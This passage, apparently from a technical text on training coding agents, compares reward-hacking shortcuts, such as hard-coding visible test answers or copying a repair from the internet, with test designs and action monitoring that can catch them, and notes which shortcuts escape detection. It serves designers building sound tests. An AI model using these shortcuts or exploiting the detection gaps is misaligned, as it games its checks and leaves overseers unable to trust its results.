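The table assumes the harness grades with its own copy of the tests, so editing the test file doesn't raise the score. "By score" means that a test lowers the shortcut's score but doesn't show why the program did badly.

| Shortcut | Renamed or reordered items | Hidden cases from the same source | Cases aimed at what the shortcut ignores | Record of the agent's actions |
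|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded visible answers | yes | usually | yes | no |
| Lazy sort, including disguised forms | no | by score, if interactions matter | yes | no |
| Guess that suits most cases | no | rarely | yes | no |
| Rule that uses interactions badly | no | by score | by score | no |
| Repair copied from the internet | no | no | no | yes, if the monitor recognises it |

Targeted test cases detect the most kinds of shortcut, but the designer has to know what a shortcut is likely to ignore. This is still easier than writing a structural check, because a designer who knows that interactions matter can write a useful test without predicting how a lazy sort might appear in the code. Unlike test cases, the record of actions can expose a copied repair even when the finished program is perfect.

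None of these tests can detect a repair that the model memorised before this training began, because the program is correct and the agent doesn't need to open a file or website to write it. To rule this out, the designer needs tasks whose solutions didn't exist when the model's original training data was collected.
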